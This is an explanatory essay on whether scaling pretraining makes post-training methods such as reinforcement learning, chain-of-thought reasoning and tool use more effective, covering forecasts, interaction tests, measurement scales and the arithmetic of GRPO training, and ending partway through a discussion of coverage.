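# Does Scaling AI Models Make Post-Training Improvements More Likely to Work?

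## What the claim says and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its developers can improve it by using more computing power and data in pretraining, the first training stage, in which the model learns to predict text. They can also improve it after pretraining, by training it further to reason through problems or by adding software that lets it search the web and run code. Forecasters of AI progress usually treat these as separate sources of improvement and add them together. The scaling tailwind is the claim that more pretraining makes a given later method more likely to work, or makes its gain larger. The rival methods-only view is that the gains come from the methods and the practice problems and data used with them, and would be about as large on a weaker model.

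The disagreement matters most to a forecaster who expects pretraining to slow. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to the Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is too short to test either view, but suppose that a shortage of data or money, or an agreement between companies, held pretraining at its current level for two years. If the methods-only view is right, improvements from reasoning training and tools would largely continue at the same pace. If there is a tailwind, those improvements would slow down too, perhaps after a delay, and a forecaster who had removed only the pretraining gains from the forecast would expect too much progress.

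### From pretraining to a working agent

This section uses a small programming task to introduce the terms. A programmer reports that a function for counting the days between two dates gives an answer one day too high whenever the period includes the end of February 1900. The task is to fix the function, which wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year.

A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a vast collection of web pages, books and code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters so that the correct tokens become slightly more probable. Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training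 tokens. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, this gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Developers can therefore scale up by increasing either N or D, and two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of pretraining.

The usual measure of how well pretraining has gone is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. It is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that was not in its training data:

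L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Consider the sentence "1900 was not a leap year, because it is divisible by 100 but not by 400." A model that gives the final number a probability of 0.9 has an error of about 0.11 on that token, while one that gives it 0.2 has an error of about 1.61. Predicting the token well requires something like the leap-year rule, which is why ability tends to grow as log-perplexity falls. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that the company had tracked log-perplexity for years, and published its fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Pachocki also listed its weaknesses: developers test on different texts, nobody knows how low the number can go, and reasoning at length before answering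 does not reduce it, even though such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do. The last weakness helps separate the two sources of progress, because log-perplexity reflects pretraining and leaves out most of the later methods.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the programmer's bug report, it might continue with a correct repair, but it might just as easily continue with a second bug report or a forum user's complaint about date libraries, because all of these follow bug reports on the web.

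All training after this point is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model to imitate them. The model then answers the report by attempting a repair. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from human preferences, as in the training behind the original ChatGPT. In RL with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check. For the date function, the check could be a set of tests that includes both 1900 and 2000, and nobody needs to show the model how to pass them.

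Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says that models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles come to break a problem into intermediate calculations and go back and forth until they have an answer. The written-out steps form a chain of thought. In the example, the chain of thought might read, "1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so February 1900 had 28 days, so the function should skip the extra day."

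The model still only produces text. A tool is a program that acts on some of that text, for instance by running code the model wrote. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Neither changes the model's parameters. Here the scaffold would open the file, run the tests, return the error message to the model, apply the model's next edit and stop once the tests pass.

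### Aschenbrenner's sum

The best-known attempt to account for these sources of progress together is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It divides the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into three parts and measures them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", the amount of compute that would have produced the same improvement.

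Compute itself grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 between the two models, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. The second part, algorithmic efficiency, covers better training recipes and architectures that yield an equally good base model for less compute. Aschenbrenner put it at 1 to 2 orders, for a total of 4.5 to 6 over four years. The essay extended trends of roughly half an order a year for each part and projected a further 3 to 6 orders by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5.

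The remaining part is "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's word for changes that release abilities a model already has. It covers RL from human feedback, chain-of-thought prompting, tools, scaffolds, longer inputs and other improvements in post-training. Aschenbrenner called it the hardest to quantify and gave examples in place of a trend:

- Human raters liked a small model with RL from human feedback as much as a model more than 100 times larger without it.
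- Chain-of-thought prompting was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems.
- On SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the tasks, against 14–23% for the coding agent Devin with its scaffold.
- On agent tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates models, the same GPT-4 base model rose from 5% to 20% with the post-training it had at release, and later to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolds.

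From these Aschenbrenner concluded that unhobbling had contributed on roughly the same scale as each of the other two.

These are large gains, and the METR figures isolate them especially well because the base model stays the same throughout. But we can't tell from them what the same additions would have done for GPT-3. Nearly all of the examples have this limitation, because each method was tested on only one model. The essay mentions that GPT-3.5 with a scaffold beat GPT-4 without one on short coding problems, which shows that a weaker model can benefit a good deal from a scaffold. We would also need GPT-4's score with the scaffold to know whether the weaker model benefits more or less than the stronger one.

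Adding up past gains does not show whether post-training gains depend on the base model, so the same total can support two different forecasts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company moves from base model A to base model B, a step worth 2 orders of magnitude of compute, and then adds a reasoning method to B that is worth 1 more. The total is 3 whether the method would have been worth 1 on A or only 0.2, since it was never tried on A. Now suppose the company stops pretraining at B and develops another method of the same kind. If gains do not depend on the base model, a forecaster should expect 1 more order of magnitude, the equivalent of ten times the compute. If each new method needs a new base model to reach its full effect, the forecaster should expect something closer to 0.2, a factor of about 1.6.

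In economic terms, the question is whether pretraining and unhobbling are substitutes, so that one can make up for a lack of the other, or complements, so that each helps more when there is more of the other. Parts of Aschenbrenner's essay treat them as substitutes. He cites an experiment by Jones (2021) with the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play made up for one order less in training. He suggests that, if language models behaved similarly, letting them think 10,000 times longer might be equivalent to 3 orders of magnitude more pretraining. But he also describes unhobbling as the release of latent abilities, which presupposes that pretraining put them there, and he concedes that a true remote-worker AI would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the essay, Dwarkesh Patel asked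 him why reasoning should be easy to add. He began with the head start that pretraining provides and arrived at "a little bit more scaling and then you figure out what goes on top." So Aschenbrenner seems to have believed that unhobbling depends to some degree on pretraining, although his three-part sum doesn't account for this.

### The case for a tailwind

Nathan Lambert, then at the Allen Institute for AI, defended the dependence more explicitly in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in Interconnects in March 2025. Lambert argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies valuable behavior already in the base model. The essay compares this to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems, often gaining more than they did from the new chassis. If post-training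 is extraction, a richer base model offers more to extract. Lambert expected GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, to be a better platform to build on than its predecessors. The essay holds that bigger base models can absorb more diverse changes, and concludes that "scaling also allows post-training to move faster."

The main evidence for extraction is how little training it takes. OpenMathInstruct 2, one of the last prominent efforts to teach mathematics by imitation, used up to 14.3 million worked examples. Lambert observed that RL on a few thousand problems can far surpass the result. So little training seems more likely to make a model use methods it had already seen in pretraining than to create mathematical ability from nothing.

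Lambert also addressed the main counterargument, that post-training teaches specific skills. OpenMathInstruct 2 supports this view because scores kept rising with more examples. Lambert answered that most of the rise comes early, as one would expect if the first examples do the eliciting, and that about a million prompts is enough for excellent instruction tuning. But Lambert accepted that post-training can teach new skills, thought it was hard to tell whether a particular skill is new, and allowed that teaching might one day become the better investment. Lambert also did not endorse the stronger idea that post-training only changes a model's style.

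Later experiments suggest that whether RL elicits existing abilities or teaches new ones depends partly on the order of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints taken during pretraining and tracked pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. RL applied directly to a checkpoint widened the range of problems the model could solve, while RL after supervised fine-tuning mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

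But elicitation alone does not establish a tailwind. Lambert's example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions with most of its pretraining unchanged. This shows that a base model can have a lot left to extract, but not that a stronger one has more, so the example supports the methods-only view equally well. The comparison of RL with imitation has the same gap, because it varies the method and not the base model.

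### The case for methods alone

People who hold the methods-only view can accept that a model needs some grounding in language and code from pretraining. They think that above a modest level of grounding, post-training gains depend instead on good practice environments, reliable automatic checks, well-chosen examples, and enough compute to train on them. A company can buy or build all of these without pretraining a new model.

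Recent history gives this view real support. Karpathy, in the review from which Willison quotes, attributed most of the capability progress of 2025 to much longer RL runs on models of about the same size as before. RL offered so much ability for the money that it took up compute that companies had meant for pretraining. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise said of Claude 3.6 and 3.7 that most of the improvement came from post-training, in a remark that Lambert quotes. And the first reasoning models needed very little extra training. Toby Ord, in *How well does RL scale*, puts the total training cost at something like 1.01 times that of the base model. If one percent more training can produce a jump in ability, then the idea behind the training looks more important than its scale. (The jump was not free, as Ord points out: much of it may have required some 30 times more compute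 each time the model answered a question.)

Karpathy's observation does not hold the base model fixed, because models of similar size can still differ in how many tokens they saw and how good those tokens were. Karpathy also described the companies as working through an "overhang" of gains that the new stage had made available. Those gains can run out, and if better pretraining is what replenishes them, the methods-only view would look correct for a year or two and then fail.

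### Three meanings of "tailwind"

People who say that scale helps post-training may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

They may mean that a method starts to work at all. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, argued in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* in June 2025 that a pretrained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it. Brown thought reasoning training on GPT-2 would have given almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. If so, any exchange rate between thinking time and pretraining, like the one for Hex, holds only above some minimum. The hosts called a similar claim, that OpenAI could not have gone straight from GPT-3 to reasoning models, an untested hypothesis. For forecasting, it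 matters whether models have already passed the minimum. Today's models have long been good enough for chain-of-thought reasoning, so that method would still work if pretraining stopped. A halt could only hold up methods that need more capable models than today's.

Or they may mean that a method which already works brings a larger gain on a stronger base model. If so, after a halt each new round of post-training would yield less than it would have on the stronger base model that was never built. The experimental results so far are mixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on chess improved faster under RL after more pretraining. But *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the extra gain from RL was largest when the model had only partly learned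 the relevant skills, and shrank once pretraining had covered most of them. Whether a stronger base model brings a larger gain therefore has to be measured in each case.

The last possibility is that researchers find new methods sooner. Lambert's phrase about post-training moving faster could mean this or the previous possibility. GPT-4 may be an example. According to Pachocki, it was good enough at using a chain of thought that OpenAI set out to train the ability deliberately, which led to modern reasoning models. A strong model may also help with the research. If scaling helps by speeding up discovery, comparing one fixed method across several base models would not reveal the tailwind. The method could give the same gain on all of them even if researchers would not have found it without the strongest one.

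## Stating the claim so that evidence can count for or against it

Four scores are enough for a first test of whether a method brings a larger gain on a stronger base model. We need a weaker and a stronger base model, and a score for each of them with the method and without it. The method has to be identical in both cases, including its practice problems and the compute that goes into it. The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

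(strong with − strong without) − (weak with − weak without)

A positive result means that the method's gain grows as the base model is scaled up. A result of zero means that the gain does not depend on the base model. A negative result means that the gain shrinks with scale, because the stronger model can already do much of what the method would add.

Medical researchers use this design to test two treatments in a single trial. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write the interaction as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where the terms are the response rates of patients given both treatments, only treatment A, only treatment B, and neither. This is the formula above in a different order, with extra pretraining as treatment A and the method as treatment B. Swapping the treatments doesn't change the result, so a positive interaction means that extra pretraining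 and the method each increase the gain from the other. A company that finds a positive interaction therefore has a reason to keep pretraining, even if most of its recent progress came from post-training.

Walter and Belo also warn that such trials are often too small to detect interactions, and the same is true of AI benchmarks. Suppose the true scores are 10% and 20% for the weaker model and 40% and 60% for the stronger one, and researchers measure each score on a separate sample of 100 problems. The interaction is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 8.5 points, so chance could easily hide it or produce an apparent interaction of that size when none exists. With 500 problems per sample, the standard error falls to about 3.8 points. Using the same problems for all four scores usually reduces it too. But reinforcement learning results can also vary between runs, and adding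 test problems doesn't reduce that variation.

*How2Everything* (2026) reports a test like this, using a series of checkpoints instead of two base models. The task is to write step-by-step instructions for goals collected from web pages, and a judging model fails any answer with a mistake serious enough to prevent the goal. The researchers took checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and gave each one the same supervised fine-tuning followed by the same RL. RL added 3.56 points to the checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points to the final one, an interaction of almost 17 points. Supervised fine-tuning added between 3.39 and 5.36 points at every checkpoint, so its interaction was close to zero. Because the interaction differed so much between the two methods, a claim about "post-training" in general is too broad to test, and a testable claim has to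 name the method.

### The answer depends on the measure

The claim also has to name a measure. In the example above, the method lifts the weaker model from 10% to 20% and the stronger one from 40% to 60%, so the stronger model gains twice as many percentage points. But the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) go from 1:9 to 1:4 for the weaker model and from 2:3 to 3:2 for the stronger one. Both odds are multiplied by 2.25, so on this measure there is no interaction.

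| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model | Interaction | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +20 | Positive | How many more tasks will the model complete? |
| Failure rate | × 0.89 | × 0.67 | Positive | How much more can we rely on it? |
| Odds of success | × 2.25 | × 2.25 | None | Does the method add the same amount of ability to both? |
| Success rate | × 2 | × 1.5 | Negative | How much cheaper is each success, if we can retry and check? |

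The last row assumes that an automatic check can recognize a correct answer. Raising a model's success rate from 10% to 20% then reduces the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem from ten to five. The method therefore halves the attempts the weaker model needs per solved problem, but cuts the stronger model's by only a third.

Other numbers can produce the same disagreement. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, whenever two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales. Pretraining and post-training both improve scores, so a researcher can always find an interaction on one of these scales and can often make it disappear by choosing a different measure. Choosing the measure before seeing the results is the only way to prevent this.

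Percentage points on realistic tasks are the natural measure for a forecaster who wants to know how much work AI will do. Odds are a better measure for the more theoretical question of whether the method and the base model reinforce each other, because equal steps in ability produce smaller changes in percentage points near 0% and 100%. Using odds assumes that scores follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, as ability rises. The probit, a slightly different S-shaped curve, often fits similar data about as well. On the probit scale, the weaker model gains 0.44 units and the stronger one slightly more, 0.51. A small interaction in odds is therefore weak evidence either way.

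The *How2Everything* result shows why the starting scores matter. Suppose, for illustration, that RL raised the early checkpoint from 1% to 4.56% and the final one from 15% to 35.33%. The final checkpoint would have gained far more in percentage points, but its odds would have grown only about threefold, compared with almost fivefold for the early one. Further training before RL would then seem to help RL when measured in percentage points and hinder it when measured in odds. The number of attempts also matters. RL improved the results of Shen and colleagues' chess models much more when they had one try at a puzzle than when they had sixteen.

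Some patterns are the same on every measure. In genetics, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. Rescaling the trait cannot remove that interaction. The equivalent for AI would be a method that lowers the weaker model's score from 10% to 8% and raises the stronger one's from 40% to 60%. The same reasoning applies if the method helps only the stronger model, or if two base models score the same before the method and the one with more pretraining scores higher after it. Conversely, if the weaker model matches the stronger one once both have received the method, then scale substitutes for the method on any measure. Such patterns deserve more weight than a difference between two positive gains. But the test has to be easy enough to register small differences, since two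 models that both score zero on a very hard test may not be equally able.

### Converting gains into compute

Adding a method's gain to the gains from pretraining, as Aschenbrenner did, requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain. When a method raises the score of a model trained with compute C, they estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the method would reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the method raised the score as much as using five times as much training compute would.

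They ran no experiments and worked from published results, mostly on models from the GPT-3 period. Most of the methods improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those questions was equivalent to a more than twentyfold increase in compute. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

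These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and some were unreliable from the start. On one set of mathematical word problems, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM improved more from chain-of-thought prompting than from growing to 540 billion parameters, which implies a gain of about 9. But the largest PaLM had been trained on too little text for its size, which made prompting look more useful relative to scaling than it should have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different group of models, seven of the eight benchmarks gave gains between 1.2 and 2. The gains were smaller partly because most of these benchmarks were less mathematical.

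Like Aschenbrenner's examples, a compute-equivalent gain measured at one model size cannot show whether there is a tailwind. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often benefit more from methods like chain of thought and tool use, but they did not try to quantify this. Their second group of models gave little support for the pattern, because chain of thought helped much more at 175 billion parameters than at 52 billion on one benchmark of algebra problems but about equally on the other benchmarks.

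We could look for a tailwind by calculating the gain at several sizes, as in this made-up example:

| Training compute | Score without the method | Score with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 10 | 10 |
| 10²³ | 20 | 25 |
| 10²⁴ | 30 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ | 40 | 55 |

At 10²³ operations, using the method raises the score as much as tripling the compute, because a model without it would need about 3 × 10²³ to score 25. At 10²⁴, it is equivalent to ten times the compute. The compute-equivalent gain is growing, as we would expect if there were a tailwind. But a company could also ask how much compute the method saves. With the method, it could match the unaided score of 30 at 10²⁴ using only about 2 × 10²³ operations, which is 4.6 times less compute rather than ten times less. Both definitions are legitimate, and they agree only when the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of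 Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the saving, and treats it as a function of compute instead of a single number. Anyone who measures one model's gain by Davidson's definition and another's by Gundlach's could find an interaction that isn't there.

The measure can also rise without any improvement in the method, because pretraining has become less effective. Suppose a method always adds 10 points on a benchmark. If ten times more pretraining also adds 10 points, the compute-equivalent gain is 10. If ten times more pretraining later adds only 5 points, the gain rises to 100. There is also no C′ to estimate when a model could never do the task without the method, as when a scaffold lets it run code. Compute-equivalent gain is best for measuring how much extra pretraining a method is worth. To test for a tailwind, researchers should report the plain scores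 alongside it.

### Gains that are the same at every scale and gains that grow

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a simple way to express the two views as an equation. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability a model gains from more compute. The constant b stands for the quality of everything else, including the training recipe and, for recent models, reasoning training.

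A method that raises b adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute. It also reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a constant factor, e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the increase in b. This is scale-invariant progress. A method that raises k makes the line steeper, so its benefit grows with compute. This is scale-dependent progress, as in the made-up scores in the table above. The tailwind is the claim that a given post-training method raises k, while the methods-only view is that it raises b and leaves k unchanged.

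Ho and colleagues assume that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve, so a fixed increase in capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. A method that raised one model's score from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 60% would therefore count as scale-invariant, because it multiplied the odds by 2.25 in both cases. If the stronger model had used 100 times as much training compute, the extra compute multiplied the starting odds by 6, from 1:9 to 2:3. The method improved the odds as much as about eight times the compute would have for either model.

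Their estimate of k, averaged over three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, is 0.168. Ten times more compute therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability, while the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.3 a year, enough to cut the compute needed for a fixed capability roughly sixfold each year. Both estimates are very uncertain. Across the three generations, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and the yearly reduction in compute could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold.

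Ho and colleagues assumed throughout that k stays the same over time. They call this a serious limitation and say they had too little data to test it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, similarly treats algorithmic progress as one quantity that does not vary with scale. So when a forecast from a model like these shows algorithms improving at a steady rate regardless of compute, it is not evidence that progress is independent of compute, because the model assumes that. Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt the assumption, since they attribute most of the past efficiency gains in pretraining itself to scale-dependent changes.

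### What each view predicts

Experiments that apply one method to several base models are the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, and few outsiders can run them on the largest models. Other evidence can help if the two views predict different results.

| Test | If there is a tailwind | If only methods matter |
|---|---|---|
| Same method on different base models | The gain grows with pretraining | The gain is about the same above a modest level of pretraining |
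| New methods on one base model | Gains shrink as developers use up the model's latent ability | Gains continue while practice problems, checks and RL compute improve |
| New methods on an old base model | They recover a small part of the progress made since | They recover most of it |
| A pause in pretraining | Post-training gains continue for a while, then slow | Post-training gains continue at about the same pace |
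| Small models given excellent data | They do well on the tasks in the data but gain less from new methods | They gain as much from new methods as large models do |

A run of successful new methods on one base model proves little by itself, because we would expect early successes under either view. Shrinking gains are also ambiguous, since some of their possible causes would slow progress on any base model. Davidson and colleagues thought that some methods, such as taking the most common of many answers, might be one-time gains with little room for improvement, and that methods aimed at the same task would probably overlap. To separate these causes from the effect of scaling, we would have to apply the same methods to a newer base model and see whether the gains recover.

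Applying new methods to an old base model is easier, because many old models are available to download. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did a narrow version of this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, newer models seemed to get higher scores from the same amount of pretraining compute. The researchers suspected the newer models had had more practice at that kind of question, so they fine-tuned old and new models on the same task data before testing them. The advantage disappeared, and both groups followed the same scaling curve. This favors the methods-only view of what had improved between the generations, since the older models needed only the right preparation. Scores still rose with compute after the adjustment, so the result doesn't show that scale is unimportant. It also may not carry over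 to long software tasks, which demand much more than multiple-choice questions.

A real pause would be the most informative of the five, because it would also show whether researchers discover fewer methods without stronger models to work with. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms keep helping even if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme possibility in which better algorithms help only while A is less than T. In that case, during a pause, capability would rise until A caught up with T and then stay at T². The two models predict the same progress until that point, so good results in the first year of a pause would not rule out a tailwind.

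The same paper gives a reason why a long pause might do less damage than past scale dependence suggests. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling and looked for such methods. If they could no longer scale, they might look for methods that make better use of smaller training runs, as some academic groups already do.

Results from small models are hard to interpret because excellent training data often comes from a larger model. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Davidson and colleagues discuss Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched a version of ChatGPT that they estimated had taken ten times as much compute. Orca's result still depended on scale, because GPT-4 had to be pretrained first, and distillation can't improve the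 largest existing model. A fair test would use data that people wrote or that automatic checks selected, or at least include the teacher's pretraining in the total compute.

### What else changes along with pretraining

Outside controlled experiments, a stronger base model usually has more parameters than a weaker one and was trained on more tokens, which its developers chose more carefully. If it then gains more from RL, any of these differences could be the reason. Knowing which one matters for forecasting, because a chip shortage would limit parameters and tokens but would not stop developers from improving the data. Checkpoints from a single training run, like those in *How2Everything*, are the same size and differ mainly in the amount of training. To separate the effect of size from that of data quality, researchers have to pretrain models specifically for the comparison.

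Later models also receive better post-training. Comparing GPT-3's improvement from the human-feedback training of 2022 with a 2026 model's improvement from the RL of 2026 would mostly measure four years of work on methods. Ho and colleagues show how large this kind of error can be. They estimated k at 0.168 within model families that shared a training recipe, but at 0.22 when they fitted one line through all the models with known compute. The models with the most compute also tended to have the newest methods, so the higher k included the effect of both. The estimated yearly improvement in algorithms fell from sixfold to less than threefold.

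The problem also affects the scores without the method. Developers now often end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, on selected data that can include worked solutions in mathematics and code. A base model trained on such solutions starts with a higher score and has less to gain from reasoning training. Comparing it with an older model that had no such training could make scale seem to replace the method, when the newer model had already received part of the method.

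Benchmark gains are hard to compare when models approach the maximum score. Suppose that a method takes a weaker model from 40% to 60% and a stronger one from 90% to 97%. The gain falls from 20 points to 7, which looks like a negative interaction, but the odds of a correct answer rise 2.25-fold for the weaker model and about 3.6-fold for the stronger. Odds can mislead too, because many benchmarks have some wrong answers in their answer keys. If a perfect model could score only 97%, the stronger model would have reached the limit, and we could not tell how much more the method had improved it. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options, so a weak model can get that score without any of the ability being tested. The best comparisons use problems that both models solve only some of the time, with and without the method.

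## How a stronger base model could make reinforcement learning work

RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so if a base model never solves a problem, RL has no correct answers to reinforce. More pretraining makes correct answers more common, which is a reason to expect RL to work better on stronger base models. How much this helps depends on how often the model succeeded to begin with, and we can calculate it for one widely used family of methods.

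### One update, step by step

Take the faulty date function from earlier. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best-known group-based method, one update goes as follows:

1. The model writes G separate repairs for the same bug report. G is often 8 or 16.
2. The training program runs the tests on each repair and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it does not.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is called the advantage.
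4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that repairs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If 2 of 16 repairs pass, the average reward is 0.125, so each passing repair has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed one has −0.125. GRPO usually also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about 2.65 and −0.38.

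If all 16 repairs fail, the average is 0, and if all 16 pass, it is 1. Either way, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, even though the developer has spent compute on all 16 attempts.

Let p be the chance that a single attempt is correct, and assume that the attempts are independent. All G attempts are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. These outcomes exclude each other, so the chance of a useful group, one with both right and wrong answers, is

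1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate p | Useful groups | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | about 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | about 110 |
| 0.1 | 81% | about 20 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 81% | about 20 |
| 0.99 | 15% | about 110 |

While the success rate p is small, the chance that a group of size G is useful is roughly G × p, so a base model that succeeds twice as often gives almost twice as many useful groups. Between 0.1 and 0.9, raising p adds few useful groups. Above 0.9 the chance falls again, and with smaller groups it starts to fall at a lower success rate. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that with groups of eight, 43% are useless at a success rate of 0.9 and about two thirds at 0.95.

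RL therefore works best on problems that the model sometimes solves. This fits the finding mentioned earlier that the extra gain from RL was largest when a model had only partly learned the relevant skills. A stronger base model can also make a fixed set of practice problems less useful, because it already solves too many of them. Developers can switch to harder problems if they have some with reliable checks. If they don't, the shortage of suitable problems limits RL, as the methods-only view would predict.

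Pretraining can have a surprisingly large effect on long tasks. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has a 50% chance of success at each step. Its chance of completing the task is about 0.1%, and only 1.6% of groups of 16 are useful. If better pretraining raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model completes the task 2.8% of the time and 37% of groups are useful, more than 20 times as many as before. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and models can sometimes go back and correct a mistake.

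Two models with the same benchmark average can produce different shares of useful groups. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem, 15% of its groups are useful. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others also scores 1%, but none of its groups are useful.

### Rare successes may be lucky

The formula counts useful groups but doesn't measure how much the model learns from each one. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the squared advantages in every useful group add up to the same total, whether one answer was right or half of them were. By this measure, the expected training signal is proportional to the chance of a useful group, though the actual change to the model also depends on the content of the answers.

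In GRPO, a single correct answer in a group of 16 receives an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group is right. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that the answer may have been correct by chance, in which case training strongly reinforces bad reasoning. This is more of a problem for weak models. Suppose a weak model has a 0.1% chance of reaching the right answer through sound reasoning and a 0.1% chance of reaching it through faulty reasoning. Half of the correct answers that training reinforces then come from faulty reasoning. If a stronger model has a 5% chance of reaching the answer through sound reasoning and the same 0.1% chance through faulty reasoning, only about 2% do. Better pretraining can thus increase the share of correct answers that come from sound reasoning, as well as the number of correct answers.

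*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many checkpoints and found that relative performance tended to be lower when every attempt failed on a larger share of problems (a correlation of −0.86). This does not show that these useless groups caused the poor performance, because a model that is doing badly for any reason will fail every attempt on more problems.

### Does next-token training make good answers more likely?

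So far we have assumed that pretraining raises p. Researchers have studied this under the name of coverage, the probability that a model gives to good answers before any training to prefer them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that compares the model with the source of its training text. If π(y|x) is the probability that the source gives to response y after prompt x, and π̂(y|x) is the model's probability for the same response, then

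Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N, for responses drawn from the source

Coverage is measured by the share of the source's responses that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the source is, so a lower share means better coverage. Suppose one in ten of the source's replies to a bug report is a particular correct repair. If the model writes that repair once in 50 attempts, it is five times less likely to do so than the source, and a developer who samples 100 answers will probably see the repair. If the model writes it only once in 100,000 attempts, the gap is 10,000 times and the developer will almost certainly miss it. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes about N attempts and a checker picks the best.

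Log-perplexity is a poor guide to coverage because it is an average. A simple model may give a probability of zero to a rare response that never appears in the training data. The model's average error is then infinite, even though it has missed only that one response. Errors also add up over the tokens of a long response. If we predicted the number of attempts from the total error alone, we would expect it to grow exponentially with response length, which would make RL on long chains of thought look hopeless.

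The main theorem shows that coverage improves faster than this. For a model trained on n examples, its bound has the form

Cov_N ≲ (1 / log N) × (fine complexity / n) + (coarse complexity / n)

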